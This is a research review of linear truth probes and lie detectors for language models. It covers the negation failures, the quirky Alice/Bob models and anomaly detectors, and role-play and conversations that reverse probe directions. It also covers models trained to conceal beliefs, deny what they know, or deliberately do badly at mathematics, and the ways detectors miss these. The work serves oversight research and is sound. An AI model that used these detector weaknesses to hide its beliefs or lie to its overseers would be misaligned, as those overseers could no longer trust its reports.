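Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) gave an early warning about truth probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt a probe designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, a small neural network that reads one activation per statement, and applied it to a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The statements were simple and covered animals, cities, capitals, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. Probes trained on all but one topic classified statements from the remaining topic with 69% to 97% accuracy, depending on the topic and the layer.

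Levinstein and Herrmann then negated test statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on scientific facts fell from 81–83% to 37–41%, and on companies from 72–77% to 43–56%. The scores on negated facts were between the 18% or so expected from a probe unaffected by "not" and the 50% expected from one with no information about truth. Accuracy on these facts was still only 53–60% when the training set covered all seven topics, including the affirmative version of every test statement, and 550 negated statements about companies.

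CCS did no better on pairs made of a statement and its negation. Its loss was low, but its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At two of the three layers, the probes had mostly learned which sentence contained the negation. At the last layer, for example, they gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. Normalisation should have prevented this by equalising the averages and spreads of the two groups, but these probes had a hidden layer, so they may have used other differences that remained.

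Levinstein and Herrmann also gave a more general argument, which applies even with better training data. Researchers can train a probe only on statements that they can label with confidence, and many other properties coincide with truth on those statements. The probe might instead learn "true and easy to verify online", "true and commonly believed", "accepted by the scientific community" or "believed by person X". Researchers can rule out some of these by adding examples, but ruling out all of them would require statements that people dispute or cannot check, which researchers cannot label with confidence. Requiring the probe's answers to be logically coherent doesn't solve the problem, because properties like these can also meet that requirement, just as they can satisfy the CCS loss. Wrong labels add to the problem, since "commonly believed" may fit them better than truth does.

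### Statements on which truth and probability disagree

Marks and Tegmark built datasets that separate truth from probability. One contained statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", another gave translations of Spanish words, and two more negated these statements. For the false city statements, they drew countries in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones, so that a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. They then measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it.

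| Statements | Correlation of truth with log probability | Accuracy if a probe read only probability |
|---|---|---|
| City is in country | 0.85 | about 93% |
| Spanish word means English word | 0.95 | about 98% |
| City is not in country | −0.63 | about 19% |
| Spanish word does not mean English word | −0.89 | about 6% |

The last column is a rough estimate that treats probability as a yes–no feature. Two balanced yes–no features with correlation r agree on (1 + r)/2 of the examples. The correlation changes sign for negated statements because a model continues "The city of Paris is not in" much as it would without "not". "France" is still the most probable country, but it makes the statement false. The negated statements are therefore a conflict set for truth and probability.

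Marks and Tegmark made a dataset called "likely" to find a direction for probability alone. They had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 snippets of text and ended each with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. The snippets make no factual claim that the last token could make true or false. One is the start of a market report on knitted sweaters, and another is a question about a programming library.

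Probes trained on "likely" classified the Spanish translations accurately, although their training data had no true or false labels. They did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability conflict. We would expect both results if the probes track probability, which agrees with truth in the translations. Accuracy well below 50% is more informative than accuracy near 50%, since it means that the probe consistently tracks something other than truth.

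Probes trained on truth labels behaved differently, as long as the training set included negations. A difference-in-means probe trained on the city statements and their negations reached accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 on the negated Spanish translations in the two larger LLaMA-2 models. A probe that tracked only probability would have failed almost completely on those translations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked this result with a classifier trained on the same data but given only the words of each statement. It scored 0.50, so neither wording nor probability explains the transfer.

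The probes generalized less well when trained only on the affirmative city statements. Most of the improvement from adding negations was on the negated translations, which cover a different topic but also contain "not".

### One feature keeps its sign and another flips

Marks and Tegmark explain these results with two features. One is truth, which has the same relation to the label in every dataset. The other might be "close association", which is high when a statement pairs a city with its country. It is high in both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false, so its correlation with truth changes sign between the dataset of plain statements and the dataset of negated ones.

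The arithmetic of the thousand statements shows why negations in the training set matter. Let T be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Suppose that the feature that keeps its sign has strength g, and that the flipping feature has strength p along a perpendicular direction. An affirmative statement then has the activation (gT, pT) and a negated one (gT, −pT). The difference in means on affirmative statements points along (g, p), which gives the scores

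affirmative statements: (g² + p²)T

negated statements: (g² − p²)T.

The probe is right about every affirmative statement, whatever the strengths are. On negated statements, it is always right if g is larger than p, at chance if they are equal, and always wrong if p is larger. The affirmative data can't distinguish these cases because the two features agree on every training example. If the training set also includes an equal number of negated statements, the average along the second direction is zero for both true and false statements, since half of each group has +p and half has −p. The difference in means then points along (g, 0), and the score is g²T for every statement.

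The same approach worked with a different pair of datasets, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", with numbers written as words. The flipping feature there could be whether the first number is larger. Training on both datasets improved transfer to the others, and on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models the probes classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. So a small set of well-chosen opposites can remove a rival feature, but only if someone has thought of that feature and can label the opposites correctly.

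Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), found the two directions in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. They describe one as a general truth direction and the other as a direction that separates true from false according to a statement's polarity (whether it contains a negation). A probe trained on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two, which would explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed. Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector that learns the two directions separately. In their summary of the paper, they report that it caught 95% of the lies LLaMA3-8B told in a set of realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. The conference abstract gives 82% for realistic lies.

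A reader of the summary asked whether the general direction is a feature that the model uses or only a combination of other features, which might not occur together in unfamiliar text. Bürger replied that they could not rule out a combination. The direction had generalized to new topics, new types of statement and realistic conversations, but a combination could do that too if its features occurred together in all of them.

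The flipping direction also has several possible descriptions. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), Schouten and Bloem applied their eigenvalue version of CCS to the city statements and found three perpendicular directions in Llama-2. One separated true statements from false ones, another separated statements by whether the claim without "not" was true, and the third separated affirmative statements from negated ones. In these data, the claim without "not" is true exactly when the city and the country belong together, and almost exactly when the statement is probable. The city statements therefore can't show which of these properties the flipping direction represents.

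### Early layers and smaller models

The relative strength of the two features changes across the layers of a single model. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separate in opposite directions for cities and negated cities. In later layers, the two directions become perpendicular and then align. We would expect this order if p starts out larger than g and later becomes smaller than g.

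*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured the change in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. Probes trained on affirmative city statements were almost perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, however, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means they nearly always ranked false statements above true ones. Testing only on affirmative statements would have shown almost no difference between these layers and later ones.

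The model also matters. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on their negations. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics on which probes carried over to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
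| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that only the more capable models have a consistent truth direction, and that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported came from the model, not the probe. To check that the probes had not created the direction, they tested them on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on that copy, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

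The trend is plausible, but 0.5 is a low threshold, and Bao and colleagues read only one layer of each model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong. Some of the failures may therefore come from the choice of layer.

Even in later layers, the truth direction for simple facts doesn't work for every kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, so their truth was decodable. A probe trained on the same task with only two cities reached 0.57 on the five-city version. In this small case, easy-to-hard generalization failed even though every label was correct. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes truth directions as ranging from general ones to ones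 that work in a single domain. Probes trained on factual truth failed to detect sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, because post-training had changed the activations. Training on all the domains together still gave a direction that worked across them.

A model trained only to predict text can still benefit from representing truth separately from probability. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with an artificial world in which each training text makes two factual claims. Either both claims follow a fixed table of correct answers, or random errors corrupt both. A model that detects an error in the first claim can improve its predictions by lowering the probability it gives to the correct answer in the second. In this artificial world, a truth feature is useful because it helps predict what comes next, whereas the probability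 of the first claim concerns text the model has already read.

### Shifting the model's answers

The results above concern what a probe can decode. To test what the model uses, Marks and Tegmark shifted its activations along a probe's direction. The prompt contained two Spanish translations labeled "TRUE" or "FALSE", then a third left unlabeled. They added the direction to make false statements look true and subtracted it to make true statements look false. The table gives the scores for the difference-in-means directions, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete effect.

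| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The directions from cities and their negations had large effects throughout, which is good evidence that LLaMA-2 uses something close to them to classify statements as true or false. The "likely" direction, in the last row, complicates this. It comes from text that makes no factual claims, and as a truth probe it does worse than chance on some datasets. Yet in the 13-billion-parameter model it moved false statements towards "TRUE" almost as far as the direction from the "larger than" statements did. With logistic regression instead of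 the difference in means, the "likely" direction had almost no effect (0.05).

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the effect may come from the correlation of 0.95 between truth and probability on the Spanish translations, but they list this among the questions they could not answer. The experiment cannot confirm or rule out this explanation because it used only affirmative translations, on which the two features almost always coincide. On negated translations, a shift towards "true" and a shift towards "probable" should move the verdict in opposite directions. Without a test on negated translations, the intervention results are weaker evidence against the probability explanation than the transfer results are.

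Adding "smaller than" statements to the probe's training data made the probe more accurate on the Spanish translations but reduced its effect on the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.71 to 0.26.

### True, believed or unknown

The statements in these datasets were deliberately simple and uncontroversial. Marks and Tegmark say their work therefore can't distinguish "true" from "widely believed", "verifiable", "uncontroversial" or "believed by educated people". For example, "Paris is in France" is both true and widely believed. For weak labels, the difference between truth and common belief matters more than the difference between truth and probability, because a supervisor's errors tend to follow what people believe and seldom follow token probabilities.

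*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied truth probes to false claims that people of an earlier era believed. It also reports a second probe, which separates these claims from falsehoods that people of that era did not believe. The second probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's, so "people once believed this" appears to have a direction of its own. This makes it possible to distinguish belief from truth, but it also means that belief is a candidate feature when the labels come from people who believe the claims. The truth probe may still track coherence or likelihood, which the paper lists as a limitation.

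A model may also have no grounds to accept a statement as true or reject it as false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026), first released in 2025, includes such statements about invented things, for example "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A probe with only two outcomes has to label this statement true or false, and a probe that reads probability would presumably label it false.

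Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained three separate probes to detect "true", "false" and "neither", and combined their outputs. The probes look at every token of a statement because information about truth can appear before the end. Across 16 open models, they found a third signal distinct from true and false, and "false" was not simply the opposite of "true". Common two-way probes did not reliably find a direction that transferred between datasets, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model. However, the "neither" statements contain made-up words, so a feature for unfamiliar words might also separate them.

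They also object to how researchers label the training data. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never learned where Bissau is has no such information for a probe to decode. Training on that label then pushes the probe towards whatever else in the activations fits. This can happen even when every label is correct, if the labeller knows more than the model. With weak labels, the labeller knows less than the model, but the probe still has to fit labels that do not match what the model knows.

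Fine-tuning can also change which claims a model represents as true along a truth direction. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, fitted a truth direction on the original Qwen3-32B, using the city and translation statements with their negations. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on artificial documents that described the users of AI assistants as helpful, exploitative, self-advancing or focused on the task. Along the unchanged direction, each copy represented the claims from its own documents as more true than the competing claims. The effect persisted when the claims were negated, which should not happen if the direction measured only association. Since the four descriptions conflict, the direction must be tracking what each model has learned to accept rather than what is true.

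### Making the false answer more probable

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of truth against probability. It tested eight probes from earlier work on Llama 3.3 70B, using a conversation in which the user asks yes–no questions and awards a point for each false answer. After many rounds in which the assistant nearly always answered falsely, the false answer to the next question was far more probable than the true one in every example. The true answer typically had a probability of only about 1%.

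A probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's city and translation statements, with their negations, had an AUROC of 0.982 in this test, so it followed truth rather than probability. A version that von Klinski and colleagues adapted to chat format reached 1.000. Another probe scored only 0.399. Its training statements were all true and differed in whether the model was told to be honest or dishonest. The probes were all linear and differed mainly in their training data.

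This result, from a newer and more capable model, agrees with what Marks and Tegmark found in LLaMA-2. Its weakness is that each question in the conversation comes with its correct answer, marked "Factual assessment: Yes" or "No", so a probe could score well by detecting whether the assistant's answer matches that word. The CCS probes may have done the same with Alice's opinion.

The probes that passed the test against probability failed a test against obedience to instructions. In this test, the user asks for a sum and the system prompt requires the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The truth probe's AUROC fell to 0.070 and the chat version's to 0.105, so both nearly always ranked the wrong answer that followed the instruction above the right answer that broke it. Marks and Tegmark had explicitly distinguished compliance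 from truth, but the statements they used do not separate the two.

Von Klinski and colleagues fixed this the same way negations had fixed the problem with association. They added questions whose instructions demand the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" before a question to which the answer is yes, and labelled each answer by its correctness. The model assigned the instructed answer more than 99% of the probability, so these examples separated truth from both compliance and likelihood. The new probe scored 1.000 on both tests, which they note is unsurprising because they designed the training data to separate these features. They expect that more rival features remain to be found, and that their probe may fail on some of them.

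## What the model knows and what a character would say

A probe meant to detect truth may instead detect what the model is about to say. Developers train language models to answer correctly, so the correct answer and the model's answer are usually the same. To find out which one the probe detects, researchers need a model that can work out the right answer but gives a different one.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built such models by fine-tuning them to answer as two characters. The model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic mistake when it contains Bob. The researchers know both characters' answers to every question, so they know which questions form the conflict set.

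### Bob's arithmetic

The 12 datasets consist of yes–no questions about cities, science, reviews, books and arithmetic. In each, Bob follows a faulty rule. For example, he assumes that the largest city in a region is its capital, and he calls a review favourable if it contains any of 2,000 positive words.

In the addition dataset, a prompt gives a sum and a name, such as "41 + 32 = 73. Alice:", and the model continues with "True" or "False". Bob adds one to the first digit of the correct result, so he accepts 41 + 32 = 83 and rejects 41 + 32 = 73. Both characters reject 41 + 32 = 75.

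Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models from 2023, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately. This gave them 96 "quirky" models. In most experiments they used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on activations from Alice's prompts, with Alice's answers as labels. At least four features match these labels perfectly. The table shows each feature's value for "41 + 32 = 73".

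| Candidate feature | Alice's prompt | Bob's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | true | true |
| What Alice would say | true | true |
| What the character in the prompt would say | true | false |
| What the model will output | true | false |

Testing the probe on Bob's prompts shows whether it tracks the correct answer or the output the model is about to give. Alice is always right, so the test can't show whether the probe tracks the correct answer or her opinion.

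The arithmetic is the same as for negated statements, with the model's output as the feature that flips. In each layer, a difference-in-means probe should therefore track either the correct answer or the output, whichever that layer represents more strongly.

### Middle layers kept the correct answer

The results roughly fit this picture. Probes on middle layers mostly kept tracking the correct answer in Bob's prompts, even though the model was about to give a different one. Probes on later layers were less predictable, and some followed the output.

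Fine-tuning did not erase the correct answers from the model. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe with correct labels on Bob's hard prompts, it reached an AUROC of 0.862 at the final layer, almost the same as the 0.867 on Alice's. The harder test is whether a probe trained only on Alice's prompts can find the correct answers in Bob's.

They measured this with a version of PGR based on AUROC. The ceiling is a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. Both are scored against the correct answers. A PGR of 0% means that a probe predicts the correct answers no better than one trained to imitate Bob.

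Mallen and colleagues also varied difficulty along with the character. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. In the addition dataset, difficulty is measured by the size of the smaller number being added. This setup resembles the situation that matters for oversight, where people can check only the easy answers and the model may be wrong on the hard ones.

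| Method | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| Fisher's discriminant | 73% | 60% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 66% | 54% |

In the harder setting, the best method reached an average AUROC of 0.79, between an average floor of 0.53 and an average ceiling of 0.87. Results varied widely between datasets. It recovered 92% of the gap between floor and ceiling on whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, but only 40% on science questions. For capitals and book authors the percentages mean little, because fine-tuning barely taught the models Bob's systematic mistakes and there was almost no gap to recover.

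CCS did much worse when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the prompts, including Bob's. It then recovered only 15% of the gap on Bob's hard questions, even though the researchers used correct answers to decide which side of the probe meant "true". PCA fell to 36%. Methods without labels are appealing because they can learn from questions nobody can label, but here the extra questions made the results worse. The theorem about yes–no properties may explain why. In a mixture of Alice's and Bob's prompts, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give differ on many questions, and both can satisfy the CCS loss.

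When trained only on Alice's easy questions, CCS and PCA had an advantage over the other methods in that they rarely followed the output and their accuracy on Alice's questions was a good guide to their accuracy on Bob's. By contrast, a logistic-regression probe could do very well on Alice's prompts and still fail on Bob's.

Prompt wording also mattered. On Mistral 7B, CCS dropped from 67% to −1% when the prompts came in ten or more styles instead of one. Logistic regression on contrast pairs dropped only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" raised CCS to 52%.

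Most of these models were trained with LoRA, but the correct answer was still largely recoverable when Mallen and colleagues repeated the experiments with all the weights free to change. The best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69%. This suggests that the correct answer didn't survive only because fine-tuning with LoRA changed so little.

### Choosing a layer without Bob's answers

A probe's success depends on the layer, and a researcher who cannot check the model's answers has no direct way to find the best one. Mallen and colleagues proposed a rule that uses only Alice's questions. Train a probe on every layer, measure its AUROC on held-out questions of the kind it was trained on, and call a layer informative if

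AUROC − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5).

The researcher then uses the earliest informative layer, which is the first layer to achieve at least 95% of the best layer's gain over 0.5. If the best layer reaches 0.90, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88. This rule gives up a little accuracy on Alice's questions to avoid later layers, where the activations are more likely to reflect what the model will say than what it knows.

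The percentages in the table come from layers chosen by this rule. Mallen and colleagues proposed the rule partly because middle layers had transferred better in the same experiments, so the percentages are not an independent test of it.

### Detecting Bob, or detecting his name

A warning that the model is answering in an unusual way could be useful even if it doesn't reveal the right answer. Mallen and colleagues used the probes to build a detector that could give this warning. For each question, they listed the probe scores from all layers, then fitted a normal distribution to the lists from Alice's easy questions. The detector measures how far a new list lies from the centre of that distribution, relative to the usual spread. Using the best probes, it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95.

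But every prompt in the detector's training data contained the name Alice, so it could have worked just by detecting a different name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* by giving the two characters 16 names each. They trained detectors on prompts with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on prompts with other names. On Mistral 7B, detection was harder or no better on every dataset except modular addition. A detector that measured distances between activations averaged an AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B.

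Detectors still did very well on arithmetic. On city populations and reviews, the Llama detectors were close to chance on average, even though Llama had learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

Johnston and colleagues also report that the distance detector for Mistral averaged 0.83 on questions where the characters agree and 0.79 where they disagree. It therefore detected Bob-like prompts about equally well whether or not Bob's answer was wrong. A detection may be enough to prompt an investigation, but the detector is a poor substitute for a truth probe.

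### How many features look like truth?

Collin Burns argued in 2022 that a model would have few enough truth-like features to list, because most possible ones would seldom be useful. On an ordinary question, a model may benefit from representing whether a claim is true and whether people would believe it. It should seldom benefit from representing what Bill Gates would think, unless the prompt mentions him.

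Burns also suggested a way to pick out the model's own view from the list. On questions that the model can answer but people can't, a feature for human opinion should give a probability near 50%, while a feature for the model's own view should give one near 0% or 100%. The test assumes that people are unsure when they don't know the answer. Bob is a counterexample because his rule gives a definite answer to every sum.

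Farquhar and colleagues reply that representing the beliefs of many groups and people helps a model predict text, but this only partly addresses Burns's argument. A model might be able to represent thousands of people's beliefs and still represent only a few of them on any given question, which is all that Burns's argument requires. The main question is how many of these features remain active when nothing in the prompt calls for them.

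In the quirky models, probes trained on Bob's answers in his own prompts mostly kept tracking Bob's answers in Alice's prompts, where the model was about to answer correctly. Each character's answer could therefore be decoded even when the other character was speaking.

The late position of the name in the addition prompts can't be the whole explanation. Because the name comes after the sum, either answer could still be needed when the model processes the sum, so computing both would be useful. But the questions about hemispheres begin with the name, as in "Does Bob think that …", and the best probe still recovered 91% of the gap there, compared with 92% for addition.

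The experiments with Alice and Bob don't show how many such features an ordinary model has. Fine-tuning created the two characters and trained each model to answer the same type of question as either character. The features for their answers didn't have to compete for space with those of thousands of other people. Mallen and colleagues think it implausible that, in most contexts, an ordinary model represents what Jennifer Aniston knows. They suggest fine-tuning models on more and more characters to find out how many can persist at once.

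The problem is also easier in this setup than in weak-label training, because a name in the prompt marks which answers are reliable and the model has learned to answer correctly in at least one context. A model trained on weak labels might behave as a human simulator everywhere and give wrong answers only where nobody can check them. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't cover this case.

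### Darwin and the aether

Historical figures avoid one of these problems, because a model learns about their beliefs before any fine-tuning. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* studied ten of them, along with five generic characters from past eras, on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. For each character, it took claims that are false today and compared those the character would have accepted, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light, with those the character would have rejected.

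The study measured how far different kinds of training moved the accepted claims along a truth probe, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. In another test, the model asserted a claim and was then asked "Are you sure?" A separate test posed questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Training | Change in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
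|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Training on the character's values and self-descriptions | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that results from training on narrow bad data, here mostly bad medical advice. In its row, the probe score is for falsehoods that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while the two percentages cover a wider set of falsehoods.

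A system prompt or the 300 answers were enough to make the model speak convincingly as the character, but its representations of the character's claims hardly moved along the truth direction. When challenged, the model often withdrew a claim while staying in character. This suggests that a model can play someone with false beliefs without representing those beliefs as true, much as the quirky models did in their middle layers. Deeper training weakened this separation between what the model said in character and what it represented as true.

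The study acknowledges that its probes may track coherence or likelihood. This matters here because it trained them on simple facts, whereas the characters' claims are plausible falsehoods. The claims averaged 0.43 after training on the 300 answers, a rise of 0.05, which implies about 0.38 before training. A probe that measured only truth should have scored them closer to 0. If plausibility raised both scores by the same amount, it would cancel out in the difference, so the small rise is more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

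Fine-tuning can also rotate the truth direction. In Llama, the direction after emergent misalignment had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the original (1 would mean identical directions). The study therefore used a new probe trained on each fine-tuned model, and the original probe gave equal or larger shifts. A probe fitted before weak-label training and used afterwards needs a similar check.

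### A conversation that reverses the probe

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for long conversations. The researchers fitted a factuality direction to yes–no answers in Gemma 3 27B. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer, wrong answers scored higher than right ones on this direction after a few examples. The direction had apparently been tracking which answer was appropriate in the context.

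They fixed this by adding opposite-day prompts, labelled according to the facts, to the probe's training data, just as Marks and Tegmark had added negations. They then replayed conversations written for or by other models, including one in which the assistant discusses its own consciousness and another in which it describes the powers of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

After each conversation, the new direction still separated right from wrong answers to general science questions, but it reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. The model's own answers changed similarly. Accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% with an empty prompt to 0% after the conversation, while accuracy on general facts was still 95%.

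When two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. A science-fiction story presented as fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representation follows the role and the model's underlying knowledge has probably not changed.

Choosing an earlier layer, as Mallen and colleagues recommend, would not have solved the problem here. The reversal appeared as soon as factuality became reliably decodable, about a third of the way through the network, and it persisted in later layers. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, so results from small models may understate the problem.

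A conversation reversed the direction, while a prompt to play Darwin barely moved it. One possible reason is that the assistant in the conversations asserted the claims that the questions were about, whereas the Darwin prompt described his era, style and the limits of his knowledge. This is more likely than an explanation based on where the studies measured. Lampinen and colleagues read the activation at the "Yes" or "No" of the model's reply, and the role-play study scored bare statements in the user's message, but that difference probably isn't enough to explain the results, since the role-play study got similar results with statements in the assistant's message. A probe trained to withstand opposite day could still confuse what is true with what fits the assistant's earlier statements.

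Both studies have limits that affect the comparison. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and the answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is less certain than the answer to a question about sound in a vacuum. They chose the chakra conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous.

### Claims without a character

False claims can also reach a model without a character to attribute them to. Kumar and colleagues used artificial documents to change what copies of Qwen3-32B represent as true. The documents presented their claims about AI users as established findings or background assumptions.

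Copies of the model still gave different estimates of users' motives after a system message stated that their training data was false. Their stated beliefs shifted even when documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training text.

The contrast with the 300 answers in character suggests that a model is more likely to represent a claim as true if the training data present it as fact than if they present it as someone's view. Weak labels are seldom attributed to anyone, so they resemble the documents more than the role-play in this respect. But Llama already had good evidence against the aether, while Qwen had much less evidence about what motivates most users, and this difference could also explain the contrast. An experiment would have to teach the same claims in both ways to separate these explanations.

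### Lies with a verified belief behind them

All these experiments depend on knowing what the model believes, which is often uncertain. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green may still represent it as blue, may have come to believe it is green, or may have learned only to produce the word "green". *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Earlier successes and failures of lie detectors on such models are therefore hard to interpret.

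Thirteen new models with hidden beliefs were trained from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. One type believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, and explains why in its reasoning. When asked directly, it reasons that it knows the user's gender, then denies knowing it.

Cooney and colleagues tested whether the belief extended beyond the training examples by posing new tasks that made it relevant without asking about it. Among models trained to believe in a particular gender, Qwen 3.5 acted on that belief in 60% of cases and Qwen 3.6 in 78%. Models trained to do badly at mathematics reasoned about doing badly on 94% of disguised problems.

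The researchers then compared lie detectors on these models and on the original Qwen models, which they had prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive system prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
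| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier based on replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The AUROCs show that some information remained. Cooney and colleagues had set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies, and that threshold was badly placed for the trained models. A better threshold would help, but an AUROC of 0.75 is still far too low to support a confident claim about what a model believes.

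Fine-tuning was not the only cause of the decline. When Cooney and colleagues gave the original models the hidden belief about gender through a system prompt, the first probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were already near chance. Both seem to have learned something specific to the kinds of lie in their own training data. The "did you lie?" probe still reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning is the likelier cause of that probe's decline.

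A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an unfair advantage because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the belief was visible in the reasoning. They point out that this circularity is hard to avoid, since researchers must already have detected the lie somewhere to show that a model believes the opposite of what it says. Such a test therefore leaves out any model whose beliefs never show.

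## Wording that stands in for truth or for harm

If true and false statements are worded differently, a probe can separate them without tracking what they claim. Correct answers in a dataset may be plainer or more confident than wrong ones, and harmful requests tend to share a vocabulary and sentence patterns such as "How to make a …". Researchers can test whether a probe follows wording by rephrasing a claim, or by changing a few words so that the meaning changes. Most of the truth and harm results below come from probes on models released between 2024 and 2026. The evidence on biased harm labels is older and comes from classifiers trained on those labels.

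### The same facts in unfamiliar words

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements without changing their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and reordered clauses in the manner of Yoda from Star Wars. They measured how unfamiliar each version was to the model by its perplexity,

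PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)),

where N is the number of tokens. A text whose tokens each had a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20.

On the original short statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of at least 0.96. The score fell as typos, punctuation and odd word order raised the statements' perplexity. Translation had a larger effect, although it did not measurably raise perplexity. The decline appeared in all four model families and all four datasets, and it was about as steep on questions the model had answered correctly in an ordinary test. With a nonlinear probe, the decline was steepest for Llama 3.1 70B (a slope of −1.53) and shallowest for Gemma 3 4B (−0.07). These slopes are comparable only within one analysis, since two analyses of the same model, probe type and question set give −1.76 and −0.53.

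Haller and colleagues conclude that a model's representation of truth depends on superficial resemblance to its training text. But they trained a new probe on every altered version, so a lower score means truth became harder to decode, not that a probe switched to following the wording. Some of the loss may also be trivial, since enough typos make a city's name unrecognisable. The result still matters for rival features because, in the example of the thousand statements, unfamiliar wording reduces a, the strength of the truth direction, and a rival that keeps its strength b may then outweigh it.

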